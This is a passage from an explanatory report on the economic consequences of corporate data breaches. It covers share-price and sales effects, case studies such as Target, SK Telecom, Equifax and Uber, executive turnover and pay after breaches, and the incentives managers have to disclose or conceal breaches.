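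Share prices fell by an average of 0.84% over three days in the 165 cases with usable data. The average fall was 1.09% when hackers took financial information and 0.23%, indistinguishable from zero, when they did not. Stolen financial data probably makes the reaction worse, but the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant over three days and only marginally significant over five. After adjusting for company size, age and other characteristics, Kamiya and colleagues estimated a larger and statistically significant difference of 1.8 percentage points.

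The analysis of company accounts focused on attacks that exposed financial information. It matched each attacked company with others in the same industry with similar size, debt and share-price performance, then compared the three years before the attack with the three years after.

| Measure | Change relative to similar companies | Statistical significance |
|---|---|---|
| Annual sales growth | −3.2 percentage points | Only at the 10% level |
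| Profit relative to assets | −0.6 points | Not significant |
| Cash flow relative to assets | −0.3 points | Not significant |
| Standard & Poor's credit rating | −0.3 notches | Only at the 10% level |
| Shareholders' equity relative to assets | −3.8 points | Significant at the 1% level |

The estimated fall in sales growth is large but uncertain. If sales grow 3.2 percentage points more slowly for three years, they end up roughly 9% lower than they would have been. A second estimate, which treats each year separately and allows for more differences between companies, gives shortfalls of 2.1, 1.4 and 1.5 points. These add up to about 5%, but none is statistically significant on its own.

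Large companies and retailers account for most of the slowdown in sales growth. This makes sense for retailers, since shoppers worried about their card details can easily go to another shop. It is less clear that breaches explain the slowdown at large companies. Hackers tend to attack highly valued companies, and investors often value a company highly because it has been growing fast, which rarely lasts. Kamiya and colleagues did not match companies on past sales growth, so some of the slowdown might have happened without the breaches.

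A *notch* is one step on a credit-rating scale, such as from BBB+ to BBB, so an average fall of 0.3 notches is equivalent to about one company in three dropping a step. The effect grew to about 0.75 notches by the third year. A lower rating usually makes borrowing more expensive, so this is a private cost to the company. But an earlier draft of the study, *What is the impact of successful cyberattacks on target firms?* (Kamiya, Kang and colleagues, 2018), found that attacked companies also took on more long-term debt. The lower ratings may therefore partly reflect the extra borrowing rather than lenders' opinion of the breach itself.

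Lending, Minnick and Schorno, who found that breached companies' shares trailed by 3.5% over the following year, also reported lower deposits at breached banks and lower sales at other breached companies. Their sample is broader than that of Kamiya and colleagues because it includes employees' mistakes and stolen laptops. The two studies agree, which makes a lasting effect on sales more believable than either result would alone. Dalmadge (2025), in *The Impact of Data Breach on Short-Term Profit Margins*, examined 441 breaches at 166 companies and found no adverse effect on margins overall. Margins fell among retailers, but the fall was not statistically significant. But a company can lose customers without any change in its margin if its profits and sales shrink in proportion.

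Kamiya and colleagues added up shareholders' losses after 75 cyberattacks and got $104 billion. Recorded costs, such as investigations and legal penalties, explained only about 1% of that. They call the rest an excess loss and interpret it as mostly damage to reputation.

This calculation greatly overstates the damage because it includes only the 75 attacks after which the share price fell. Even if breaches had no effect, shares in about half of all companies would fall around the announcement by chance. If shares varied as much as those in the study by Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, the companies whose shares happened to fall would lose about 3% on average. The average company in Kamiya and colleagues' sample was worth $59 billion, so a 3% fall would be a loss of $1.8 billion, more than the $1.4 billion average in the 75 cases. Shares in very large companies vary less, but chance could still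 explain much of the $104 billion. Kamiya and colleagues also had cost records for only 21 of the attacks and in effect counted the costs of the other 54 as zero.

Competitors' shares also fell, by an average of 0.37% over the same three days. Shares in Equifax's competitors had fallen after its breach too. Investors seem to have been more worried about similar attacks across the industry than hopeful that competitors would gain customers.

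### Target

The retailer Target is the standard example of a company whose breach drove customers away. Hackers were in its systems from November 27 to December 15, 2013, during the busiest shopping weeks of the year, and took personal information on about 70 million customers. Target disclosed the breach on December 19, and its shares fell 2.2% that day, a loss of about $890 million.

The recorded costs were much smaller. Target eventually reported $292 million of expenses, including legal settlements, and insurers covered $90 million of that. It also committed $100 million to more secure payment technology, though it would probably have had to make some of that investment anyway.

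If the $890 million fall was an accurate forecast, investors expected about $690 million of other losses, mainly lost sales. But a single day's movement is a rough guide, since an ordinary 1% move in Target's shares changed its market value by about $400 million.

Target's earnings fell by far more than investors seemed to expect. The company earned $5.52 billion before interest and tax in the four quarters before the breach and $3.94 billion in the four quarters after it. Kamiya and colleagues list this $1.59 billion fall among the breach's effects on the company. At the American tax rate of the time, the fall was about $1 billion after tax. If the breach caused all of it, one year of lost earnings was larger than the entire one-day fall in Target's market value.

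The breach can't have caused all of the fall in Target's profit. In 2013 Target opened more than 120 stores in Canada, where customers complained of empty shelves and high prices. It lost almost $1 billion there that year and announced in January 2015 that it would leave the country. Target was already losing money in Canada before the breach, so only the increase in those losses contributed to the fall. A gain of about $390 million from the sale of Target's credit-card business also made profit in the earlier period unusually high.

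Some of the damage surely came from the breach. Sales at Target's established American stores fell 2.5% in the quarter that included it, and some people stopped shopping there in the days after the news. By late 2014 Target's shares had regained their earlier price, although the whole market had also risen. Comparing total earnings before and after the breach can't separate its effect from that of the Canadian stores. A careful estimate would compare Target's American stores with those of similar retailers, quarter by quarter.

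### SK Telecom and Coupang

Mobile phone service is a good test of whether customers leave after a breach when switching is fairly easy. Customers in South Korea can keep their number when they change networks, and the three networks offer much the same service. In April 2025 the largest, SK Telecom, reported that an attack on its main servers might have exposed SIM data for all its users. A thief with that data could copy a SIM and take over someone's phone number.

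SK Telecom offered new SIMs to all 25 million users and stopped signing up new customers for several weeks. In July it waived exit fees. It also announced more than 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in compensation and security spending, according to New Kerala's *SK Telecom's 2025 Profit Crashes 73% After Massive Data Breach*.

Ahn (2026) reported in the Korean article *From the Brink Back to Normal Trust* that 1.6% of customers left each month in the second quarter of 2025, compared with 0.8% a year later. The rate before the breach was also about 0.8%, so churn had roughly doubled. For a company with about 22.5 million mobile customers, that implies about 540,000 extra departures in three months, most of them before the company waived exit fees. Asia Business Daily puts the total loss at more than 650,000 subscribers.

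About 3% of SK Telecom's customers left. The rest stayed even though the breach may have exposed all of them, two competing networks were available and, for a time, there was no exit fee. Some would have lost a family or home-internet discount by leaving, and others may have decided that a free SIM solved the problem.

Even so, the breach was expensive for the company's owners. SK Telecom (2026) reported that operating income fell 41% in 2025 and net income 73%. The breach did not cause all of this, because the group had also sold some subsidiaries, which reduced revenue. The parent company's own accounts exclude subsidiaries, so they are a better guide to the breach's effect. TelecomTV's *SKT pins 2026 hopes on AI after annus horribilis* (2026) gives the parent's operating income as 812 billion won, down 46.7%, or about 710 billion won.

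Departing customers account for less than half of that fall. The parent company's revenue is about 550,000 won a year per mobile customer, so 650,000 customers would bring in at most 360 billion won a year. They were gone for at most eight months of 2025, so the lost revenue was no more than about 240 billion won. Most of the remaining loss must have come from new SIMs, a 50% discount on bills and other compensation. The government also fined SK Telecom about 135 billion won, which the company has contested.

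The threat of losing customers can therefore cost a company more than the customers it loses. SK Telecom could not tell who was about to leave, so it gave discounts to millions of people who would have stayed anyway. If it did so partly to keep more customers from leaving, the 3% figure understates how much customers' freedom to leave cost the company. Political pressure must have mattered too, and it is hard to say how large the discounts would have been without it. Whatever the motive, the discounts shifted part of the breach's external cost onto SK Telecom.

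SK Telecom's business recovered within about a year. It signed up 51,842 new customers in April 2026, compared with 29,900 for KT and 16,102 for LG Uplus, according to government figures cited in Jung (2026), *A Year After the Hack, SKT Retakes the Lead*. Its third-quarter operating profit rose from about 48 billion won in 2025 to 552 billion won in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *SK Telecom swings to net profit in Q3 as operating income surges*. The increase was so large partly because the company had booked the cost of compensation a year earlier.

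SK Telecom has not replaced most of the customers it lost. By mid-2026 it had gained 220,000 phone subscribers since its low point at the end of 2025, about a third of the number that had left. It reported gaining 210,000 of them from January to March. KT had also suffered a breach in 2025 and waived its exit fees for two weeks around the New Year, so much of the recovery probably reflects customers leaving KT rather than forgiving SK Telecom. Shin Min-soo, a Hanyang University professor who praised SK Telecom's response at a seminar in October 2026, said trust was still not fully restored.

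Leaving an online shop is easier still, because there is no contract to end. In November 2025 Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, disclosed a breach affecting about 33.7 million customer accounts. It then offered each account holder vouchers worth 50,000 won, or nearly 1.7 trillion won in total. The real cost must have been much lower, because customers could spend the vouchers only with Coupang, and most of the value was for its travel and luxury services, so many people presumably never used them all. Vouchers also bring customers back to the shop, whereas a discount on a phone bill doesn't stop them leaving the following month. Coupang's fast delivery and paid membership scheme also give customers a reason to stay, since competitors may not match that convenience.

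### Why business customers leave more slowly

A company that buys software usually signs a contract for a year or more. It then connects the software to its other systems and trains its staff to use it. Replacing the software after a breach can take months and may create new security problems.

Early churn figures are therefore a much less useful measure of customers' reactions for business software than for shops or phone networks. Suppose a software company's contracts last three years and expire evenly over time, and that 12% of its customers decide after a breach not to renew. Only one contract in twelve comes up for renewal each quarter, so the company loses 1% of its customers in the first quarter. The full loss would take three years to appear, and by then other events would make it hard to trace to the breach.

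Prospective buyers should react to a breach sooner than existing customers, because they don't have to replace the company's software. F5 raised its sales forecast three months after disclosing the theft of its source code. That is better evidence about new buyers than about existing customers, many of whom would not yet have had a chance to leave.

Business customers can also punish a supplier without leaving. They can demand a security audit, negotiate a lower price at renewal or give their next project to a competitor. Churn figures don't capture any of this. A single large customer can matter more than thousands of shoppers, so a supplier that depends on a few such customers has a strong reason to protect whatever they care about, which may be only part of the total harm. A bank that buys software will press its supplier to protect the bank's own data and systems, but has much less reason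 to press for protection against harm to strangers.

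## Consequences for chief executives and security officers

Customers can ask for better security, but managers set the budget, and they also consider what a breach could cause them to lose personally. Those losses can remain after the share price recovers, as when a chief executive has been dismissed.

The spending rule from the first section can be extended to cover this. Suppose a chief executive owns a fraction s of the company and would personally lose an amount K after a breach, through lost pay and damaged prospects. Each extra dollar of security spending costs the chief executive s dollars and makes a loss of s × L + K less likely. The best choice for the chief executive is the z at which

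−p′(z) × (L + K ÷ s) = 1.

This is the rule for minimising everyone's costs, with K ÷ s in place of the external loss E. Because the chief executive's share of the company, s, is usually tiny, even a small personal loss, K, can have a large effect. A chief executive who owns 0.1% of the company and stands to lose $280,000 would spend as if the company faced another $280 million of losses, which is about what Home Depot's breach may have cost card issuers. In principle, boards could correct underspending quite cheaply.

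The formula assumes that chief executives expect to be in the job when the breach happens and give an unlikely event its proper weight. In the 2018 draft of the study by Kamiya and colleagues, the average listed American company had a 0.47% chance a year of a reported attack of the kind studied. At that rate, someone who runs a company for five years has about a 2% chance of facing one, which is easy to ignore. If a manager's bonus is tied to this year's profit, approving security spending also reduces that bonus.

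The head of security also has a lot to lose from a breach but usually can't set the budget, so a penalty that falls mainly on that person may do little to change what the company spends.

### Who loses a job

Banker and Feng (2019), in *The Impact of Information Security Breach Incidents on CIO Turnover*, found that boards seem to punish executives for the kinds of failure they control. They studied 348 companies from the annual lists of 500 published by the magazine InformationWeek between 2008 and 2016, and sorted breaches by cause:

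- *System deficiencies* include faulty software and hacks of poorly maintained systems. In 2011, for example, a fault on Bank of America's website showed customers the account data of other people with the same surname.
- *Criminal fraud* covers cases such as an insurance employee who had legitimate access to customers' applications and sold them.
- *Human error* covers cases such as a lost laptop.

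Chief information officers, who run companies' computer systems, were 72% more likely to leave after a breach caused by a system deficiency. Breaches caused by fraud or human error had no such effect. Chief executives were more likely to leave after breaches caused by either system deficiencies or human error, which fits their wider responsibilities. Chief financial officers were no more likely to leave after any kind of breach.

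Even with a 72% increase in turnover, most chief information officers keep their jobs after a system failure. If one in ten leaves in a normal year, about one in six would leave after a failure. Banker and Feng tried to count only forced departures by excluding retirements, promotions, deaths and mergers. Their count probably still includes some people who left for a better job, and it misses dismissals that companies describe as retirements.

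The strategy study *Learning from Digital Failures?* (2020) reports a much larger effect. It covers 1,807 large and medium-sized American companies between 2005 and 2016, of which 108 suffered breaches of personal data. A breach made a company about ten times as likely to replace its chief technology officer, or whoever did that job.

The tenfold estimate is hard to believe. The published correlation between breaches and departures is almost zero, which implies that companies replaced their technology chief in about 5% of years, with or without a breach. The tenfold figure appears only in a model that compares each company with itself in other years and adjusts for its size, earnings and board. There were perhaps eight departures in breach years, and the plausible range is from about three to nearly 40 times. Some technology chiefs may well lose their jobs because of breaches, but this study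 isn't enough to estimate how many.

Replacing the technology chief didn't clearly prevent further breaches. The estimated risk of another breach was 32% higher afterwards, but the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a sevenfold rise. Selling an unrelated subsidiary seemed to work better, with an estimated 58% reduction in risk, though this reduction was significant only at the 10% level.

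The study interprets the departures as largely symbolic, partly because they were more common at companies whose earnings were higher than in the past. If boards were trying to fix badly run companies, departures would presumably be more common where earnings had fallen. Departures also didn't depend on how far the share price had dropped. One anonymous executive described a company that replaced its technology chief after a breach, lost the replacement after nine months, and then went through two more. The executive wasn't sure that anything had really changed.

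Other researchers found no increase in chief executive departures. According to a Warwick Business School summary of an early version of Tosun's study, Tosun and Daniele Bianchi found that 41 breached companies were no more likely than similar companies to fire their chief executive. Tosun found the same in the published version, which covered 58 breaches. Kamiya and colleagues found no significant increase in changes of chief executive over three years. They cite Hilary, Segal and Zhang, who found similar results for executives in general, and Nordlund, who found that board directors were more likely to leave after a breach.

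| Study | Role | Departures after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Banker and Feng | Chief information officer | 72% more likely after system deficiencies; no effect of fraud or human error |
| Banker and Feng | Chief executive | More likely after system deficiencies and human error |
| Banker and Feng | Finance chief | No effect |
| *Learning from Digital Failures?* | Chief technology officer | About ten times as likely |
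| Tosun | Chief executive | No more dismissals in the year of the breach |
| Kamiya and colleagues | Chief executive | No significant increase over three years |

The disagreement about chief executives is probably smaller than it looks. Tosun's sample of 58 companies is far too small to detect a moderate effect. If companies normally fire 3% of their chief executives each year, the sample would include about two dismissals, and doubling the risk would add only two more. Tosun also counted a dismissal only if it came in the same year as the breach. Target disclosed its breach in December 2013 and its chief executive left the following May, so his departure wouldn't have counted.

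The type of breach explains part of the difference. Tosun left out accidental leaks, and Kamiya and colleagues studied only break-ins by outsiders, so neither could have found the effect of human error that Banker and Feng found. But the type of breach doesn't explain the conflicting results for hacks. Kamiya and colleagues counted every change of chief executive, including ordinary retirements, which would make a small rise in dismissals harder to detect. Banker and Feng's companies came from a magazine's lists of leading users of technology, and a system failure may be more embarrassing for such companies.

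All of these samples end by 2019, so they do not show how boards have behaved since the United States introduced its four-day disclosure rule or since prosecutors and regulators began to pursue individual security chiefs.

Leadership changes after cyberattacks appear more common in surveys. Security Magazine's *One-third of organizations changed leadership after a cyberattack* reports a survey of more than 1,600 security and technology leaders, in which a third of organisations had changed leadership after an attack. But respondents had faced an average of 47 attacks in the previous year, so almost any change of leadership would have followed one, whether or not the attack caused it.

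### Bonuses, options and later pay

In Tosun's published figures, chief executives' pay at breached companies stayed at about $11.5 million a year for the next five years, while pay at the comparison companies fell from about $10 million to $8 million. The gap widened because the other executives were paid less, so the claim that chief executives get a pay rise after a breach is mostly a misunderstanding. Warwick said in its summary that they were more likely to receive one than executives at other companies.

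Bianchi and Tosun suggest that breached companies invest in their existing chief executive to fix structural flaws. A problem with the comparison group seems at least as likely an explanation, since pay at large American companies generally rose during the 2010s. Either way, the results contain no evidence that chief executives lost money.

Kamiya and colleagues found that breaches reduced chief executives' bonuses but not their total pay. Over the three years after an attack, the share of pay given as a bonus fell by 5 percentage points relative to similar companies. For a chief executive earning $10 million, that would shift $500,000 from the bonus to other pay. They also cite Larcker, Reiss and Tayan, who reported in 2017 that breached companies almost never cut executives' pay.

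The larger change was in the kind of stock-based pay executives received. After an attack, restricted stock rose by 10.4 percentage points as a share of total pay, and stock options fell by 6.6 points. *Stock options* give someone the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, so they gain value if the share price rises and go unused if it falls. *Restricted stock* consists of actual shares that the executive can't sell for some time, and it loses value when the price falls.

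Suppose a company's shares trade at $100. If it skips a security upgrade, there is a 95% chance that the saving lifts the price to $101 and a 5% chance that a breach cuts it to $80. Skipping the upgrade costs a shareholder 5 cents a share on average. Someone with an option to buy a share at $100 gains $1 if there is no breach and loses nothing if there is one, and so gains 95 cents on average.

Moving from options to restricted stock therefore brings a chief executive's interests closer to those of shareholders, but it does not address the external cost of a breach. Because the board makes this change after a breach, it can improve security beforehand only at other companies whose boards follow the example.

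In a change that may matter more, breached companies also became 19 percentage points more likely than similar companies to make the board or one of its committees explicitly responsible for company-wide risk.

### Target, Equifax, Coupang, Yahoo and Microsoft

Famous breaches make the risk to executives look larger than the statistics do. Target's chief information officer resigned less than three months after the company disclosed its breach, and its chairman and chief executive, Gregg Steinhafel, followed in May 2014. But the board might have replaced him anyway because of Target's losses in Canada.

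The Equifax departures are easier to attribute to the breach. The company replaced its chief information officer and chief security officer eight days after announcing the breach, and its chief executive, Richard Smith, left 11 days later. Equifax called all three departures retirements, so a study that excluded retirements would miss them. Smith received no bonus for 2017 but kept a pension worth about $18 million.

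Park Dae-jun, who ran Coupang's South Korean business, resigned over the breach in December 2025. Bom Kim, the founder, who ran the American-listed parent, did not resign with him. Kim held most of the votes that elect the parent's board, so the board could hardly threaten to dismiss him.

Yahoo cut the pay of its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, mainly because of how the company had handled a breach. Its security staff knew in 2014 that state-backed hackers had got in, but Yahoo didn't tell the public until September 2016. A board committee found that senior executives and lawyers had failed to investigate properly. In March 2017 the board withheld Mayer's 2016 bonus, worth up to $2 million, and she gave up an annual share award normally worth about $12 million. Yahoo's top lawyer resigned without severance pay.

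Those are large penalties compared with what the breaches cost Yahoo's owners. Verizon, which was buying Yahoo's internet business, cut its price by $350 million, and Mayer's $14 million was about 4% of that. Few chief executives of large companies own close to 4% of the shares. By the formula above, a manager who expected this penalty should have taken security very seriously. There is no reason to think Mayer expected it, and she was still entitled to about $23 million when the sale went through.

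Microsoft's pay cut was much milder. After the Chinese and Russian breaches, Satya Nadella asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024, and he received about $5.2 million instead of $10.7 million. His total pay still rose by 63% to $79 million, mostly in shares. Microsoft also tied a third of the individual-performance part of senior leaders' bonuses to their work on security. That change could affect behaviour more than the one-off cut, because executives know about it beforehand and it doesn't depend on a breach being discovered.

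A pay cut differs from most other costs of a breach because the company keeps the money. Microsoft's shareholders gained the $5.5 million that Nadella lost, though the amount was far too small for them to notice.

### The job market for security chiefs

A *chief information security officer* (CISO) runs a company's defences against hackers. Demand for CISOs seems strong enough that losing one job need not end a career. The research firm IANS (2025) reported that their average pay rose by 6.7% in 2025 and 15% changed employers, up from 11% the year before. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the survey covered more than 560 CISOs in the United States and Canada, whose companies' security budgets grew by only 4%.

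Figures for how long CISOs stay in a job vary widely. Myers, in *The CISO Dilemma*, gives an average of 18 to 26 months, which would mean roughly half or more leave each year. If 15% leave each year, the average stay is closer to seven years. IANS's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent Than Ever* gives an average tenure of nine years, but most respondents had held the role at several organisations, so the figure probably covers their whole time as CISOs.

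The shorter estimate looks too low for companies in general. The IANS surveys' estimates may be too high, because people who lose their jobs after a breach and leave the profession won't answer the next survey. None of these figures comes from a comparison of breached companies with others, so they can't be used to measure how often CISOs lose their jobs because of a breach.

The 2026 survey suggests why CISOs might leave voluntarily. In it, 52% of respondents said their responsibilities were no longer fully manageable, and nearly seven in ten were open to moving within a year. *Growing CISO Role Poses Risks for Companies* (Cambridge Judge Business School, 2026) describes a report by Simon Learmount that calls the position unsustainable. High pay may partly compensate CISOs for the risk of taking the blame. If so, shareholders pay for that risk whether or not a breach occurs.

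### Joe Sullivan and the hidden breach at Uber

Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, was convicted for what he did after a breach. In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied its data. According to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*, the hackers had the personal details of 57 million customers and information on 600,000 drivers.

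The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, was already investigating Uber's security because of an earlier breach. Sullivan had testified to it under oath ten days before, but he didn't tell it about the new breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its *bug bounty* programme, which normally rewards researchers who report flaws without exploiting them, and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data.

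New managers found out the following year, fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach. In 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of *misprision*, which means concealing a serious crime committed by someone else. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison. The judge gave him three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and community service.

On appeal, Sullivan argued that the jury should have had to find a direct link between his conduct and the FTC's investigation. The appeals court held that an earlier case ruled this out (opinion included in papers filed with the U.S. Supreme Court, 2026). His lawyers told the Supreme Court that the government had prosecuted him for protecting hundreds of thousands of drivers' information from exposure. On June 29, 2026, the court refused to hear the case (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026), so the convictions stand.

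Sullivan's lawyers have a point about the drivers, since the stolen data apparently never spread. A quiet payment sometimes protects customers better than a public announcement that sends other criminals looking for the data. But Sullivan could have paid the hackers and also told the FTC. He was convicted for deceiving an investigation, and a security chief who is honest with regulators has little to fear from them.

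Prosecutors never charged Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive at the time, although evidence at the trial indicated that he knew about the payment. Uber avoided prosecution by co-operating and had earlier paid $148 million to settle claims by the states. If only the security chief faces criminal charges, a chief executive has less reason to object to a cover-up.

### Tim Brown and the SEC

In October 2023, the SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown, over what the company had said about its security. The SEC had never before accused a security chief of fraud over a cyberattack. SolarWinds had said in a statement on its website that it used strong passwords and tightly controlled who could reach its systems. The SEC quoted internal documents that described much weaker security, including a presentation in which Brown warned that the company's critical assets were very vulnerable.

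In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims, including those about what SolarWinds told investors after it discovered the Russian attack. Some fraud claims about its earlier descriptions of its security survived, according to Parker Poe's *Key Takeaways for Companies After SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark SolarWinds Enforcement Action* (2025). A year later the two sides told the court they had agreed on a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025).

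The settlement never took effect. On November 20, 2025, the SEC dropped the whole case "with prejudice", so it can't bring the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) gives no reason beyond the agency's discretion, and adds that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether Brown had misled anyone. A later SEC could therefore sue another security chief on the same theory, and the 2024 ruling would give it some support.

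Brown kept his job but spent two years facing a fraud case. Security chiefs at other companies worried that regulators would use honest internal warnings against the people who wrote them. American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit* describes the fear that security chiefs would stop documenting weaknesses, though nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

A security chief can avoid this kind of liability by fixing the weaknesses or promising less, so that the company's public description of its security matches the internal one. Writing less down also avoids the liability and is cheaper, but it makes the company less secure, because a chief executive is unlikely to pay to fix a problem that nobody has put in a report.

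### Punishing the breach or the cover-up

A manager who has just discovered a breach can't undo it, but can still choose whether to reveal it. Let D be the manager's personal loss from disclosing the breach, H the loss if someone else exposes it after a cover-up, and q the probability of exposure. A manager who thinks only of these losses will hide the breach if

q × H < D.

If one hidden breach in five comes out, the punishment for hiding a breach has to be more than five times the punishment for the breach itself to deter concealment. A board that fires its security chief after every breach may therefore hear about fewer of them. Sullivan's conviction encourages disclosure, since a criminal record and the risk of prison make the punishment for hiding a breach much greater than the loss of a job.

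The same inequality limits how much boards can achieve by punishing weak security. A manager who would hide a breach expects to lose q × H, and one who would disclose it expects to lose D. Once D exceeds q × H, raising D further gives managers more reason to hide breaches but no more reason to prevent them. Severe penalties for concealment therefore make penalties for weak security more effective.

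If companies punish managers only for concealing breaches, managers will report every breach they find but have no personal reason to prevent one. They also escape any penalty for a breach they never find, so a manager who expects bad news might cut back on looking for it. A bonus based on specific work, such as replacing old accounts or testing the company's ability to detect intruders, avoids this problem because the manager loses money for neglecting the work even when no breach comes to light. However, boards may reward work that is easy to count but does little for security.

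Companies can also *indemnify* managers, which means promising to pay their legal costs and damages. Expert Insights' *Fired Or Burned Out* cites a study in which 12% of CISOs at the thousand largest American companies had no such protection for breaches, compared with 47% at smaller organisations. Where a company does pay, a civil case against its CISO mostly becomes another cost to shareholders, so the company has a somewhat stronger reason to prevent breaches and the CISO has a weaker one. A company cannot take over a sentence of probation or prison, so a criminal penalty for concealment still falls on the person who hid the breach.

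## Explanations for small penalties

If a company's share price barely moves after a breach, its board has little reason to punish the managers responsible or give their successors a bigger security budget. In the largest samples, share prices fall by about 0.3% on average. Measurement bias could partly explain why the fall is so small, but there are other explanations.

Penalties may be small because breaches cost companies little, or because most of the harm falls on outsiders or insurers. Investors may have already allowed for the risk, or may be unable to judge the damage. They may also think breaches are so common that they learn little about a company from another one. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and only some of them imply that companies spend too little on security.

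### Low direct costs

The best-known evidence that breaches are cheap is a 2016 study of 12,000 cyber incidents by RAND researcher Sasha Romanosky. Romanosky counted the costs of investigating an incident, notifying and compensating customers, and dealing with lawsuits. The mean cost was about $6 million and the median about $170,000. According to RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), most incidents cost the company less than 0.4% of its annual revenue.

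Romanosky compared this with an estimate that businesses lose 5% of their revenue to fraud. He concluded that companies lack a strong incentive to spend more on security, and that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing". *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think* (Schneier on Security, 2016) concluded more bluntly that it often makes business sense to underspend on security and pay for the breaches.

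Modest spending may well be rational for the company, but the comparison with fraud doesn't show that it is. A loss that is small compared with fraud can still be worth preventing if prevention is cheap.

It also matters greatly whether the mean or the median breach cost is used. Under Gordon and Loeb's 37% limit, a company certain to suffer one breach a year at the median cost of $170,000 should spend at most $63,000 on prevention. At the mean cost of $6 million, the typical annual security budget of about $200,000 falls within the limit if the chance of a breach without any protection is at least about 9% a year. This check is rough because breaches at very large companies, which have bigger budgets, pull up the mean.

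Breaches have become more expensive since then. Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026) uses American cyber-insurance claims and found that the median cost rose from $61,000 in 2019 to $110,000 in 2024 (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026). The most expensive tenth cost at least $920,000 (HIPAA Journal, 2026). Pain and Romanosky (2026), writing for the Geneva Association, an insurance-industry research group, report a much larger rise in the median, from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years. The worst tenth of incidents in their data averaged more than $28 million in 2024. Verizon's median is probably lower because insurance claims include many small incidents that never make the news.

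Even $3 million is only 0.006% of the value of a $50 billion company. Such low direct costs explain why shares in large companies don't fall by 5%, but they are too low to explain a fall of 0.3%. If the average fall at these companies is 0.3%, investors must expect other losses, such as lost sales. For a company worth $1 billion, $3 million is 0.3% of its value, so direct costs alone could account for the fall. This fits the larger percentage falls that Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali found at smaller companies.

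### Harm to other people and companies

If outsiders bear most of the harm, their losses should be large compared with the company's, as card issuers' losses were after the Home Depot breach. Share prices should also fall further when the company has to compensate outsiders. The larger falls after payment-card breaches fit this, since banks can prove what a stolen card cost them.

Haislip, Kolev and colleagues (2019), in *The economic cost of cybersecurity breaches*, looked for harm to competitors. They studied 353 breaches disclosed between January 2010 and March 2018 and, for each breach, about 33 other listed companies in the same narrow industry. Over three days, the breached companies' shares did 0.18% worse than the market, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The competitors' shares did 0.13% worse, a combined loss of about $148 million per breach. Over a 16-day window, the loss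 exceeded $840 million. Auditors also charged the competitors more in the year of the breach.

The higher audit fees are a real cost to companies that hackers had not attacked. The share-price losses are harder to interpret, because they may reflect a danger that already existed. If investors learn from a breach at one retailer that all retailers are easier to hack than they thought, competitors' shares fall too. Preventing the breach would have delayed this discovery without making the competitors any safer. The $148 million is therefore not a good estimate of the external cost in the spending rule.

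The fall in competitors' share prices is also less certain than a sample of 11,508 returns would suggest, because many of those returns come from the same industry on the same days. When Haislip and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of 353 competitors, the fall was consistently significant only in the 16-day window.

External harm doesn't always justify more spending on prevention, either. *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* describes work by Anderson and colleagues, who found that the indirect costs of typical online fraud, mainly spending to prevent it, were about ten times the direct losses. They argued for less prevention and more law enforcement. Arresting a gang protects all its future victims, whereas better security at one company may just send the gang to another.

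### Investors who can't judge the damage

The cost of a breach may still be unknown when the share price reacts. Econofact's *How Much Do Cybersecurity Breaches Really Cost and Why Does It Matter?* cites a Congressional Research Service report in which loss estimates for the Target breach ranged from $11 million to $4.9 billion. Haislip and colleagues report that two years after the Equifax breach, the company's head of security told a conference it was still uncertain how many records hackers had taken.

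If investors usually underestimate the damage, share prices should keep falling after the first few days. Amir and colleagues' 30-day results and Lending and colleagues' one-year results fit this prediction, though Tosun's small study does not.

*The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) covers companies in the Russell 3000, a broad American share index, from 2022 to 2024, and reports lasting damage to shareholder value. ISS STOXX and ISS-Corporate carried out the study, and ISS-Corporate has a commercial interest in the result because it has a cyber-risk business.

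Hilary, Segal and Zhang (2016), in *Cyber risk disclosure*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from small share-price reactions. They found that listed companies disclosed little about their cyber risks. If companies had been hiding something important, a breach should have shocked investors, but share prices barely moved. They therefore concluded that poor disclosure had not caused a market or regulatory failure.

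Haislip and colleagues found that share prices fell by an average of half a percent over three days after a cyber breach. For comparison, share prices fall by an average of 1.3% when a company announces an *impairment*, an admission that something it owns is worth less than its accounts state.

This argument about disclosure is sensible, but it assumes investors can judge the damage once a breach becomes public. If they can't, they may not react to a serious loss. Even perfectly informed investors have no financial reason to react to harm that falls on other people.

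### What a breach reveals about a company

A breach can lower a share price by changing what investors think of the company. The D&O Diary, a blog about executives' legal liability, suggests that investors may take a breach as a sign of poor controls and weak board oversight, and so reassess the whole company's governance. They have less reason to reassess it if hackers regularly breach well-run companies too.

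Suppose half of all companies are careless about security. If hackers breach 12% of the careless companies and 8% of the careful ones each year, a breach raises the probability that a company is careless from 50% to 60%. If they breach 18% of the careless companies and 2% of the careful ones, the probability rises to 90%. Hackers breach 10% of all companies in both cases. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often they breach careless companies than careful ones, so a breach can be strong evidence of carelessness even when breaches are common.

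*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* summarises a theoretical model by Kamiya and colleagues that uses a similar idea. In the model, an attack does no damage to a company's reputation if the company had already chosen the best level of exposure to an ordinary, well-understood cyber risk. The total cost is much larger when the attack exposes personal information.

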